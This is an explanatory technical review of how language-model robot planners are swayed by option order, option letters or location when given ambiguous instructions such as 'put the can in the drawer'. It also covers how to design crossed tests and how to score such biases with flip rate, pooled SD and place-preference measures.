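# Order and location preferences in language models given ambiguous instructions

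## How a robot's language model picks one reading of an ambiguous instruction

Large language models now serve as planners for robots. A person gives an instruction in ordinary words, a camera system or a written description identifies the objects in the room, and the model proposes the next action for the robot's control software to carry out. Everyday instructions are often ambiguous. If someone in a kitchen with two drawers asks the robot to put a can "in the drawer", the planner must either choose a drawer or have the robot ask which one. If it chooses the top drawer, the cause may be that option's position in a list, the letter labelling it, or a preference for top drawers themselves. One choice is not enough to tell these causes apart, and each needs a different fix.

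### What makes an instruction ambiguous

An instruction is ambiguous when it fits two or more actions in the scene. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Pick up the cup", which is clear if there is one cup and ambiguous if there are several. Their dataset, *AmbiK*, contains 1,000 ambiguous kitchen tasks, each paired with a clear version. They treat every task as if nobody had spoken before, though in a real home an earlier remark about the ceramic cup might settle which cup is meant.

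Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, distinguish this problem from the kinds of ambiguity that linguists usually study, such as a word with two meanings or a sentence that parses in two ways. They call the drawer problem instance ambiguity, which occurs when the instruction uses a general class name and the scene holds several objects of that class. They also warn against using a model's confidence to detect ambiguity, because a model can be very confident about an ambiguous instruction and hesitant about a clear one. A planner that strongly prefers one drawer would be confident even though the instruction is ambiguous.

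Some ambiguous instructions have more than one acceptable reading. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tested a planner called KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, and for "Bring me a cola" they accepted either a Coke or a Pepsi. For "Put the Coke in the drawer", however, the person had one of two drawers in mind and didn't say which. The researchers picked the intended drawer at random, with equal odds, so a planner that always chose the top drawer would have been wrong about half the time. *Introspective Planning* (2024), a later paper on robot planners with the same kind of kitchen tasks, includes a similar case, "Bring me that soda", where two cans fit the description but the person wants a specific one.

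### From the instruction to five letter probabilities

KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question. In the main experiments, PaLM-2L, a 2023 Google language model, wrote the options and then chose among them.

Take the instruction "Put the Coke in the drawer please". The prompt describes a counter with two closed drawers, a top one and a middle one, along with three waste bins. On the counter are a Coke, a bottled unsweetened tea and a Pepsi. Before the task come several worked examples, each with a scene, an instruction and four options that differ in meaning, and the model continues the pattern by writing four options for the Coke. KnowNo then adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles all five. Ren and colleagues print the resulting list, which in shortened form runs:

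- A: lift the Coke, with no destination named
- B: Coke into the top drawer
- C: Coke into the bottom drawer
- D: an option not listed here
- E: lift the Pepsi instead

A second prompt repeats the scene and the instruction, shows the list, and asks for the letter of the correct option. Before a language model produces any piece of text, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. KnowNo uses the probabilities of A, B, C, D and E, rather than just the letter produced, as the planner's confidence in the five options.

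The robot then uses a threshold to decide whether to act or ask. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold from labelled examples (400 of them here), and the options whose probability passes it form the prediction set. The robot acts if the set holds one option and asks if it holds several. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with "Place the bowl in the microwave" and two bowls on the counter. The model gave 0.44 to the plastic bowl and 0.41 to the metal one, both above the threshold of 0.21, so the robot asked which bowl. If the model had given 0.80 to one bowl and 0.05 to the other, the robot would have acted without asking, even though the instruction and the scene would be just as ambiguous.

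Giving each plan a letter avoids two problems with comparing the probabilities of whole sentences. The first is that a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces, so longer sentences tend to score lower whatever they mean. The second is that the model may give quite different probabilities to two sentences that describe the same plan, such as "Open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it". With one letter per plan, length stops mattering, and so does paraphrase if the options differ in meaning. But the model may respond to the letter itself, or to its place in the list.

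Ren and colleagues shuffle the options to prevent this kind of bias, and later work supports doing so. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined models that write their own multiple-choice questions and found that they place the correct answer unevenly. LLaMA models favoured A in two of the settings, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and nearly all models put too few correct answers at D. The study did not cover robot plans, but a planner that writes its own options could easily put the most likely drawer in the same slot each time, and a bias towards choosing that slot would then look like good judgement. Shuffling breaks the link between an option's slot and its likelihood on average over many tasks, but it doesn't correct the bias in a single task, because the model sees those options in only one order.

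Shuffling also cannot fix a mismatch between the options and the scene. The kitchen in the Coke prompt has a top and a middle drawer, but the list offers a top and a *bottom* one. Ren and colleagues also use "bottom" when they describe the intended goals, so they probably meant the same two drawers throughout. However, a model that took the prompt literally could choose the top drawer because only that option names a drawer in the scene, even if it had no preference for top drawers.

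Robot planners still work in broadly similar ways. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a system that prompts a model to score each candidate behaviour between 0 and 1 against the person's instruction. The system uses another prompt to write the clarifying question.

### List position, letter and place

An order effect is any change in the model's choice that comes from rearranging the options or their letters without changing the options' content. Either of two preferences can cause an order effect.

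A *list-position preference* is a tendency to choose options at a certain position in a list, regardless of their content. A planner that favours the first option puts the Coke in the top or middle drawer depending on which is listed first. It would do the same if the options weren't labelled with letters.

A *letter preference* is a tendency to choose a certain option letter, whatever it stands for. Putting the letters out of order separates this from a preference for list position. If the middle-drawer option comes last but is labelled A, a planner that favours A opens the middle drawer. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions one possible cause, that "A" may be more frequent than "D" in English text. It suggests a different cause for position preferences, that the option listed last is the most recent thing in the model's input.

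A *place preference* is a tendency to choose a particular location however the options are ordered. For example, the planner chooses the top drawer whether that option comes first or last, and whether it is labelled A or E. Because this produces no order effect, someone who shuffles the options and sees the same answer every time might conclude that the planner is sound, although the test shows only that it is consistent.

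Most published tests label the options alphabetically from the top of the list, so a preference for A cannot be distinguished from a preference for the first option. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, in place of PaLM-2L, it leaned strongly towards options D and E and against A and B. Because D and E were also the last two options in every list, this could be a preference for either letter or position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, found order effects in models as recent as GPT-5.2, but they also kept A first and D last throughout. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) tried to separate the two effects and attributed the bias mainly to letters. List position had a smaller, less regular effect that varied with the model and the task.

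Order and location preferences probably affect ambiguous instructions more than clear ones. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 models on exam-style questions with the options in several orders and found that answers changed mostly where the two leading options were close in probability. Given one question whose answer changed and one whose answer didn't, picking the question with the narrower gap identified the one that changed about 85% of the time (the median across pairs of model and benchmark). The study didn't test robot instructions, but two drawers that fit an instruction equally well should produce a similar near-tie, which any slight preference would be enough to decide.

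### Where the top-drawer claim comes from

The claim that a robot's language model prefers the top drawer comes from one remark about one task. The last figure in the appendix of *Robots That Ask For Help* shows seven kitchen tasks with their options, the acceptable answers and two prediction sets. One set comes from KnowNo and the other from Simple Set, a simpler method that uses the same probabilities and adds options to the set, most probable first, until their total probability passes a target.

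In one of the seven tasks, the counter holds a Sprite, a bag of kettle chips and a Coke, and the instruction is "Put the soda in the drawer".

| Letter and list position | Option | In KnowNo's set | In Simple Set's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | top drawer, Coke | yes | yes |
| B, second | an option not listed here | no | no |
| C, third | middle drawer, Coke | no | yes |
| D, fourth | middle drawer, Sprite | no | no |
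| E, fifth | top drawer, Sprite | no | yes |

Only "top drawer, Coke", which was what the person wanted, entered KnowNo's set, so KnowNo did not ask for clarification. In the caption, Ren and colleagues note that the person happened to mean the top drawer, and they say the example displays "the inherent bias in LLM", such as a bias towards the top drawer over the middle one. They may be right, but they show the task in only one order, and the result has too many other possible explanations to prove a location preference.

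The winning option was listed first and labelled A, so a preference for first options, for the letter A or for top drawers would each lead to the same choice here.

The soda was also ambiguous, a fact missing from the caption. Two sodas and two drawers make four readings, and two of them, A and E, involve the top drawer. If a preference for the top drawer were the only influence, A and E should have scored about the same, and the robot would have had both in its set or neither. Something also separated the Coke from the Sprite. It could have been a preference for Coke, or equally a preference for the first option or the letter A, which would also explain the drawer without any location preference.

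The ranking in Simple Set's column fits the caption, but a model that favoured the ends of a list would have produced the same ranking. Because Simple Set adds options in order of probability, its set shows that the model ranked A, C and E above B and D. The model therefore ranked the top drawer above the middle drawer for both the Coke (A over C) and the Sprite (E over D). However, the shuffle had put both top-drawer options at the ends of the list and both middle-drawer options inside it.

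Other tasks in the figure hint that list order affected PaLM-2L's choices. For "Bring me a bag of chips", options A, B and C each named a different bag and all three were acceptable, but Simple Set chose A and E. Option E, the last on the list, was to put the jalapeño chips in the recycling bin, so the model ranked throwing chips away above two correct answers. Simple Set also included "An option not listed here" in two of the three tasks where it was option A, and in none of the four where it was further down. However, KnowNo's single choices across the seven tasks include every letter from A to E, so no one letter or position dominated. Seven tasks are far too few to settle whether list order mattered, but they make it hard to rule out in the soda case.

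Ren and colleagues sampled the figure's tasks at random, but only from cases where KnowNo's set held a single, acceptable option and Simple Set would have asked for help. If the person had meant the middle drawer and KnowNo had still settled on the top one, the case could not have appeared. The figure therefore doesn't show how often the planner chose the top drawer, or how often that was a mistake. Measuring either would require every drawer task in the experiment, including the failures.

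The order in which the kitchen description lists the drawers may also have affected the model's choice. The figure omits that description, but in the Coke prompt it names the top drawer before the middle one. If the soda task used the same order, the model may have favored the top drawer because it was mentioned first. Shuffling the options would not remove this effect, which would look like a preference for the drawer itself.

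## Testing whether the model prefers a list position, a letter or a place

The soda result could have come from a preference for a list position, a letter or a place. To tell these apart, a test has to give the model the same choice many times and change one feature at a time. Outside the list, it also has to change which drawer the scene description mentions first and what the drawers are called.

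### Writing the instructions

The test needs instructions that fit two equally acceptable places. For example, the scene might have two closed, empty drawers of the same size, both within the robot's reach, and the instruction might be "Put the can in the drawer". "Put the forks in the drawer" would be a worse choice, because many people keep forks in the top drawer. To check each item, researchers can ask several people to read the scene and say which drawer they would expect the speaker to mean. The item is suitable if they split about evenly. If most of them pick the top drawer, a model that does the same may be correctly guessing what the speaker meant. The test needs many such items, with different objects, rooms and kinds of place, such as shelves, hooks and bins.

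Each item also needs an unambiguous control, such as "Put the can in the middle drawer", with the same options. Half the controls should name one drawer and half the other. If the model gets the controls wrong only in certain orders, its order effect is strong enough to override a clear instruction. If it gets them wrong in every order, it is probably misreading the scene or the list, and its answers to the ambiguous items are weak evidence of its preferences.

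Another useful control is to use meaningless content. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built 1,000 questions from random words and gave each four random answers, so the content could not favour any answer. Someone testing a robot can do the same by replacing the two destinations with invented words. Any remaining preference must come from the prompt's format or from the invented words themselves, and swapping their order shows which.

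### Arranging the list, the letters and the scene

Each option should appear at every list position with every letter. With two drawers, this takes four prompts. The top drawer is listed first as A, first as B, second as A and second as B, and the middle drawer gets the other position and letter.

KnowNo's lists have five options, which can be ordered in 120 ways. Rotation needs only five lists. The tester moves the first option to the end of the list and repeats this until each option has occupied each position. Rotating the letters separately gives 25 prompts, in which every option appears with every combination of position and letter. But rotation keeps neighbours together. If the top-drawer option starts directly above the middle-drawer option, it stays above it in four of the five lists. Adding the rotations of the reversed list evens this out and brings the total to 50 prompts per item.

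Letters that run out of order look odd, which may itself affect the model. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. A further version with a dash in front of every option is therefore worth running, so that the model has to write out its choice instead of giving a letter. Nowak and colleagues use this format, with a small language model to match each written answer to the nearest option.

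The next step is to swap the order of the drawers in the scene description, so that "a top drawer and a middle drawer" becomes "a middle drawer and a top drawer", and to run every list with both versions. If the model favors whichever drawer the description mentions first, its preference is not for a place.

Renaming the drawers "left" and "right" shows whether the model also prefers other locations. If they are called "red" and "blue" instead, a planner that works from text alone has no information about which colour is on top, so a preference for top drawers should disappear. A planner with a camera can still detect which drawer is higher. If it still favours the upper drawer when that drawer is red in half the scenes and blue in the other half, the preference is for the location rather than the word "top".

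If the provider reveals the probabilities of the letters, a tester can record them for every prompt. With more than two options, the tester can divide the top drawer's probability by the middle drawer's and ignore the rest. If the provider does not reveal the probabilities, the tester can ask each question many times with random sampling on and count the answers, though this gives a rougher estimate. If 45 of 50 answers are the top drawer, the best estimate is 0.90, but the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.96.

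Repeated samples also show how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same, which is the baseline for any order effect. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) compares this baseline with the effect of reordering in models that sort items into ranked categories. For most models, reordering changed the answers significantly more than resampling did. The four exceptions also generated the most hidden reasoning text, and their answers generally varied more between samples. In such a model, a tester could miss a real order effect unless they take many samples.

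### A worked example

In an invented example, a model choosing between two drawers gives the top drawer a probability of 0.90 when it is listed first and 0.60 when it is listed second. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so an even split has log-odds of zero. The log-odds of 0.90 and 0.60 are 2.20 and 0.41.

If the place preference pushes towards the top drawer in both prompts, and the order effect helps it in one and hurts it equally in the other, then:

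- place preference + order effect = 2.20
- place preference − order effect = 0.41

The place preference is the mean of the two, 1.30. This converts back to a probability of 0.79, so the model would choose the top drawer 79% of the time if order had no influence. The order effect is half the difference, 0.90. On its own, it would make the model choose the first of two equally attractive drawers 71% of the time.

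Probabilities would be less useful, because the same effect changes a probability by different amounts depending on its starting value. In this example, the order effect raises a probability of 0.79 by 11 percentage points when the top drawer comes first and lowers it by 19 percentage points when the drawer comes second.

The two prompts cannot show whether the order effect of 0.90 comes from list position or from letters, since the first option was also A. Suppose the tester adds the two prompts in which B comes above A:

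| Top drawer's list position | Its letter | Probability of top drawer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | A | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| first | B | 0.83 | 1.59 |
| second | A | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| second | B | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The log-odds average 1.90 when the top drawer is first and 0.70 when it is second. Half the difference, 0.60, is the list-position preference. The log-odds average 1.60 when the top drawer is labelled A and 1.00 when it is labelled B, so the letter preference is 0.30. The two preferences add up to the 0.90.

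All of this assumes that the effects add in log-odds, meaning that each multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Here the place preference multiplies the odds of the top drawer by 3.67, and the order effect multiplies or divides them by 2.45. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same assumption to analyse choices with no right answer, such as which of two baby names a model prefers, and counts "presented first" as one of the factors. Zheng and colleagues based their correction method on a similar assumption, that the model's prior for a letter multiplies its belief about the content.

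The assumption that the effects add can fail, since a model might favour A only when A is in its usual place at the top of the list. Four prompts can reveal this, but two cannot, because some pair of effects will always fit two results exactly. If the effects add, the two prompts with letters in the usual order should have the same average log-odds as the two with letters reversed. In the table the averages are 1.30 and 1.29, so the assumption holds. If they had been far apart, the tester would have had to report the four results separately.

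Researchers should do the calculation for each item before averaging, and report the spread across items. An average place preference of zero could mean that the model has no preference, or that it strongly prefers the upper drawer in kitchens and the lower one in offices.

### Experiments that separate letters from list position

Zheng and colleagues made the first large attempt in 2023, with 20 models and three sets of exam-style questions. For each letter, they computed the share of questions a model got right when that letter was correct. They then took the standard deviation of these shares, which would be zero for a model with no bias. GPT-3.5's standard deviation on MMLU was 5.5 points with ordinary lists and 5.1 when the researchers shuffled the letters, so that B could appear anywhere in the list. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its answer,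 so they attributed the bias mainly to the letters.

Without letters, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B leaned only slightly toward certain positions, but LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still leaned strongly. Removing the letters slightly increased the overall lean in two LLaMA 2 models on two of the three question sets, which suggests that their letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out.

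Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling test on 11 models and found it inconclusive because the change in bias varied widely between models. They then replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols that have no natural order, including a section sign and a Cyrillic letter. They shuffled only the symbols in one version and only the answer texts in another. The bias still changed unpredictably, and they could not say how much each source of bias contributed.

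They also found less bias when they kept the letters in the prompt but scored the text of each answer instead of its letter. Removing the letters, as Zheng and colleagues did, changes both the prompt and the way the model answers, so some of the resulting drop in bias may have come from the change in how the model answers.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the closest published experiment to the crossed test in *Unveiling Selection Biases*. They asked six models each question twice and counted how often the answer changed. In one comparison they reversed the letters and left the options in place. In another they reversed the options together with their letters. In a third they reversed the options but kept the letters in their usual order, as ordinary shuffling does.

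PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 responded more to list position than to letters in 17 of 18 combinations of model and question set. On ARC, a set of school science questions, PaLM 2 changed 5% of its answers when the letters moved and 14% when the options moved. KnowNo's planner belongs to the same model family as PaLM 2, so list position is more likely to explain the planner's preference in the soda task than Zheng and colleagues' results suggest.

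The exception was PaLM 2 on Winogrande, where each question asks which of two things completes a sentence. With only two candidates, this is also the question set most like a choice between two drawers. The percentage of answers that changed was:

| Model | Only the letters move | Only the positions move | Both change, as in ordinary shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 24 | 10 | 35 |
| Gemini Pro | 15 | 46 | 62 |
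| GPT-3.5 | 22 | 30 | 41 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 4 | 97 | 100 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 89 | 4 | 100 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 96 | 20 | 100 |

The three LLaMA models look identical under ordinary shuffling because each changed essentially all its answers. The separate comparisons show that the smallest model followed list position and the two larger ones mostly followed letters. Removing the letters would probably help the larger two and do little for the smallest.

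The results for GPT-3.5 seem to conflict. Zheng and colleagues found almost no preference for any position once they removed the letters, while Wei and colleagues found that moving the options mattered more than moving the letters on all six question sets. They used different versions of the model and measured different things. An answer can change because the model consistently favours the first option, or because two options are nearly tied and any disturbance can change which one it picks. Wei and colleagues' count includes both kinds of change, whereas changes with no consistent direction would largely cancel out in Zheng and colleagues' measure.

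More recent work strengthens the case that list position matters even without letters. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models numbered lists of 5 to 160 candidates and found that their choices became more concentrated near the start as the lists grew. With 160 candidate diagnoses, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list. The models still favoured early candidates on three datasets when the researchers reversed the numbering, so a preference for low numbers could not explain the pattern. However, most of the models were small and open, the questions had right answers, and the effect was weaker in short lists like KnowNo's.

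Removing the letters from answer options does not eliminate order effects. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three families of image-and-language models remained sensitive to order without them. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, models that wrote the options themselves put the correct answer first more often when the letters were removed.

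Whether letters or list position has the larger effect depends on the model, and the balance can differ between two sizes of the same model. None of these experiments used ambiguous robot instructions, so a tester has to run the crossed test on the planner being evaluated.

### How the test can go wrong

Unequal options can create the appearance of a preference or hide a real one. If only the top drawer has room for the can, choosing it every time is sensible and doesn't show a place preference. A large difference in quality can also hide an order effect. The effect of 0.90 in the worked example would move a probability of 0.99 only to 0.976 or 0.996, which a tester counting answers would probably miss. The wording of the options also needs checking. Alzahrani and colleagues had to edit exam questions with answers such as "all of the above" before they could reorder them, and a robot's option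 to use "the other drawer" would cause the same problem.

Most test software shuffles only the options, so testers can easily change the list by accident without changing the scene description. The experiments above don't measure how much the description's order matters for a robot. The nearest evidence is from Li and colleagues, who gave eight models 20 documents and tried the one containing the answer in five different positions. In English, accuracy differed by about 3 points on average between the best and worst positions. That effect is small, but the questions had right answers, and it could be larger when a robot chooses between two equally good drawers.

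With too few items, a chance result can look like a preference. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose D, the last option, for 22 questions in a small sample of 50. For a simple count of how often a model chooses the top drawer, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points with 50 items and about ±5 with 400.

A kitchen should count as one item even if the model is asked about it 100 times. Blumer and colleagues compared each pair of names or numbers up to 100 times, in both orders and with 50 wordings, but counted each pair once when they tested for significance. They also checked what would happen if the choices followed an arbitrary fixed ranking. Under one such ranking, palindromic numbers won only 32% of their comparisons, which was statistically significant even though the ranking had nothing to do with palindromes. Similarly, the top drawer could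 win in a handful of kitchens because of something else those kitchens share.

A tester should also use several phrasings of both the instruction and the request to choose. Blumer and colleagues found that the wording of the question changed the strength of every preference they checked for this effect, by more than chance would explain. Some of the changes were easy to explain. For example, "which one would you put first?" led the model to pick the name that came first alphabetically. It was less clear why commands seemed to produce a stronger lean towards the first option than other wordings did. This matters for robots because people usually give them commands.

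Worked examples in the prompt can themselves create an order effect. When Li and colleagues added five examples to the prompt for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the gap in accuracy between its best and worst answer positions grew from 15 to 57 points. For GPT-5.2, the gap shrank slightly, from 3.6 to 2.2 points. On the random-word questions from *ABCD*, where guessing would give 25%, some models scored above 95% because the correct answers in the examples were in the same position as the correct answer to the question. If most of the worked examples in KnowNo's prompt end with option A, or with something going into a top drawer, the planner may be copying them. The tester should therefore vary the answers in the examples and also run the test without examples.

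## Scoring how far list order changes the choice

Running every instruction in several orders produces a grid of choices, with a row for each instruction and a column for each order. Researchers usually reduce this grid to a single number. Some count how often the choice changes, while others measure how unevenly the choices are spread across list positions. These scores can rank two models differently, and none of them detects a preference for the top drawer.

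### Counting the choices that change

The simplest score is the share of answers that change between two list orders, which Wei and colleagues call the fluctuation rate. This covers every order of two drawers but only two of the 120 orders of KnowNo's five options, so a planner that makes the same choice in both could still make a different one in a third.

The *flip rate* is the share of items on which the chosen content changes at least once across all the orders tested. Comparing letters instead would miss some changes. Ok and colleagues give the example of a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small language model, answered A in all four rotations of the list, so it chose a different kind of energy each time.

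Ok and colleagues found an average flip rate of 47% with all 24 orders of four options, compared with 38% with the four rotations alone. The models' ranking barely changed, so rotations are good enough for comparing models, but they underestimate how often order changes the choice.

The flip rate also includes changes that have nothing to do with order. GPT-6 Luna had a flip rate of 34% over four rotations. Two calls with the same prompt disagreed on 17% of questions, and two calls with different orders disagreed on 21%, so reordering added only about four percentage points. The 34% can't be compared directly with the 17%, because four calls have more chances to disagree than two.

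The flip rate also doesn't show which way the choices move. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports two studies in which a decision model compared pairs of items in both orders, with similar flip rates of 8.8% and 8.5%. But in one study the model favoured the second-listed item by 3.6 percentage points of probability, and in the other it barely favoured either position.

Finally, order can change a model's probabilities without changing its choice. The model in the earlier worked example gave the top drawer a probability of 0.90 when it came first and 0.60 when it came second. A planner that takes the most probable option chooses the top drawer both times, so its flip rate is zero. For a planner like KnowNo, which compares probabilities with a threshold, the tester should report both the flip rate and the change in log-odds.

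### Measuring where the answers fall

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, by Zheng and colleagues, measures letter bias with the recall standard deviation (RStd). Recall is the model's accuracy when a given letter is correct. For example, LLaMA-30B got 68% of MMLU questions right when the researchers moved every correct answer to A, 54% at B, 50% at C and 41% at D. The standard deviation of these four recalls is 9.7 percentage points.

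Zheng and colleagues preferred recalls to a simple count of letters because a benchmark may put more correct answers at C than at A, and an unbiased model would then choose C more often. But RStd measured on a single order can also be distorted if the questions with D as the answer are harder. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found a clear example of this on MMLU. They had GPT-4.1 mini score each option without seeing the others, so list position could not affect it. Its accuracy on questions with D as the answer was 77.4%, and rose to 82.6% when they excluded questions whose correct answer was an option like "all of the above". Such options made no sense in isolation and were nearly always at D.

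Hanna and Feng avoid this problem for other methods by rotating the options, so that every correct answer appears at every letter. Even then, RStd can be low when order has a large effect. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, its RStd on MMLU fell from 5.56 to 0.81, while its flip rate only went from 55% to 53%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model still changed its answer on over half the questions, but its accuracy no longer depended much on which letter was correct.

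Another approach compares how often the model chooses each letter with how often that letter is correct. *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a score called CKLD. If *p* is the share of correct answers at a letter and *q* is the share of the model's answers there, CKLD is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all the letters. It is zero when the shares match at every letter, even if many of the model's answers are wrong. It is infinite if the model never chooses a letter that is sometimes correct. In Wei and colleagues' tests, LLaMA 2 7B never or almost never chose D (0.00% of the time), although D was the answer to 24% of the ARC questions.

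RStd and CKLD both require correct answers, and "Put the can in the drawer" has no correct answer in the scene. The alternative is to put every option at every position equally often and compare the model's answers with an even spread across positions. A model that ignored order would choose each of five positions 20% of the time. The divergence from an even spread is the sum over positions of *f* × log₂(*K* × *f*), where *f* is the share of answers at a position and *K* is the number of options.

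The *pooled standard deviation* of selection rates, or pooled SD, is a simpler measure of the same unevenness. It is the standard deviation of the shares *f* across the positions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports these shares for policy options listed in random order. In its escalation scenarios, a Claude model chose the first of five positions 22.1% of the time and each of the others between 18.8% and 20.0%, giving a pooled SD of 1.1 percentage points. With 29,580 answers, even this small unevenness was highly statistically significant, so a tester should report the size of an effect as well as its significance. A tester also can't tell from the shares how many individual choices would have changed in another order.

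### Why the pooled score is a product

Ok and colleagues proved that if every option appears at every position equally often, the pooled SD is the product of the flip rate and the *positional skew*. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the position shares among the flipping items alone.

Suppose a model answers each item once per rotation. If an item doesn't flip, the model chooses the same content every time. That content occupies each position once, so each position gets 1/*K* of the item's answers. The total across items can therefore be uneven only if some items flip.

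Let *F* be the flip rate and *g* the share of the flipping items' answers at a given position. The share of all answers at that position is a weighted average of the two groups:

*f* = (1 − *F*) × 1/*K* + *F* × *g*

Subtracting the even share, 1/*K*, from both sides gives:

*f* − 1/*K* = *F* × (*g* − 1/*K*)

So each position's deviation from an even share is *F* times the deviation among the flipping items. Multiplying every deviation by the same number multiplies the standard deviation by that number, and therefore:

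**pooled SD = flip rate × positional skew**

The derivation doesn't use a correct answer. A tester only needs to know which option the model chose and its position in the list, so the scores work equally well for instructions with two acceptable readings. RStd splits similarly when the orders are balanced, but its second factor is the spread of accuracy among flipping items, which requires correct-answer labels. With two options, RStd equals the pooled SD whichever drawer the tester labels as correct.

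The balance is essential. If the top drawer comes first in every prompt, a model that always chooses the top drawer puts all its answers in first position. Its pooled SD is then 0.5, the maximum for two options, even though no answer has flipped. When Ok and colleagues used random sets of four orders instead of balanced ones, the pooled SD typically differed from the product by about a sixth. They can correct for this without labels by subtracting the unevenness that the non-flipping items contribute.

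### Ten instructions in both orders

Suppose a planner receives ten instructions that each name two drawers, and each instruction is run in both orders, for a total of 20 runs. On four instructions, it picks whichever drawer is listed first, so its choice changes with the order. On the other six, it picks the same drawer in both orders, the top one in three cases and the middle one in three.

The planner chooses the first position all eight times on the four flipping instructions, and six times out of twelve on the six stable ones. In total, it chooses the first position 14 times out of 20, or 70%, and the second 30%. Both shares are 0.2 away from an even split, so the pooled SD is 0.2. The flip rate is 0.4, and the skew is 0.5 because the flipping items' shares are 1 and 0. Their product is 0.2, which matches the pooled SD, as expected.

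Other planners can get the same pooled score, or a score of zero, for very different reasons:

| Planner's behaviour on the ten instructions | Flip rate | Positional skew | Pooled SD | Divergence (bits) | Top drawer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| four flip, all following the first position | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 50% |
| ten flip, seven following the first position and three the second | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 50% |
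| four flip, two following each position | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| none flip, top drawer every time | 0 | none to measure | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The planner that flips on all ten instructions has the same pooled SD as one that flips on four. Ok and colleagues found a real pair like this. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, had nearly the same pooled SD as the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a logic test, but the opposite combination of flip rate and skew. When they compared base models with versions that had received further training, the pooled SD and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in about one in six of the cases where both clearly changed. The two factors also matter when correcting a model, since some corrections in the study mainly reduced the skew and others the flip rate.

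The skew can be large by chance when few items flip. With four flipping items, a planner with no preference for either position would still follow the same position in all four about one time in eight. The maximum skew also depends on the length of the list. It is 0.5 for two options but 0.4 for five, so a tester shouldn't compare skews between lists of different lengths. If the letters stay in their usual order, the skew combines letter and list-position preferences, which only the crossed test can separate.

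### A separate number for places

The planner that picks the top drawer in all 20 runs has no order effect. It chooses the first position ten times and the second ten times, so its flip rate, pooled SD and divergence are all zero. It would get the same scores if it always chose the middle drawer or whichever drawer the person meant.

Place preference needs a separate score, which is the share of choices that go to a place minus the share of instructions in which people meant that place. In KnowNo's drawer tasks, where both drawers were equally likely to be intended, a planner that always chose the top drawer would score 50 percentage points for that drawer (100% minus 50%). If people meant the top drawer 80% of the time, the score would be 20 points. A score of zero doesn't prove that the planner chose correctly, since it could pick each drawer at the right rate but for the wrong instructions.

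Flips can hide part of a place preference. With two drawers, an instruction that flips always contributes one choice of the top drawer and one of the middle drawer, which pulls each drawer's overall share towards 50%. If the model had chosen the top drawer for all six stable instructions in the first row of the table, the order scores would be unchanged, but the top drawer's share would be 80% overall and 100% among the stable instructions. Both shares are therefore worth reporting.

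*More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) found a similar separation in models that choose a point on a rating scale. The models made the same choice under two random orders of the options on only 58% to 78% of items. Randomising the order weakened their bias in how they used the scale, but much of it remained. Accuracy is a poor substitute for these scores because reordering made some answers right and others wrong, so average accuracy never changed by more than 0.95 percentage points.

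### Flips gather on close options

In the worked example from the crossed test, the order effect was 0.90 in log-odds, so the choice should flip if the model would choose the top drawer between 29% and 71% of the time without any influence from order. Outside that range, the model prefers one drawer strongly enough to choose it in both orders. The same order effect can therefore produce many flips or none, depending on how evenly matched the options are.

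Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, attributed order sensitivity partly to uncertainty among the leading options. Ok and colleagues found that answers change mostly where the two leading options are close, which supports this explanation. They tested 41 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, from seven families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The 12 benchmarks had two, four or ten options per question, and each question was asked once per rotation of the options. They took the most probable letter as the model's answer and measured the gap between the two most probable letters in the original order.

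The 85% success rate mentioned earlier is a median area under the curve (AUC) of 0.85 for using the narrower gap of flipping items to tell them from stable ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

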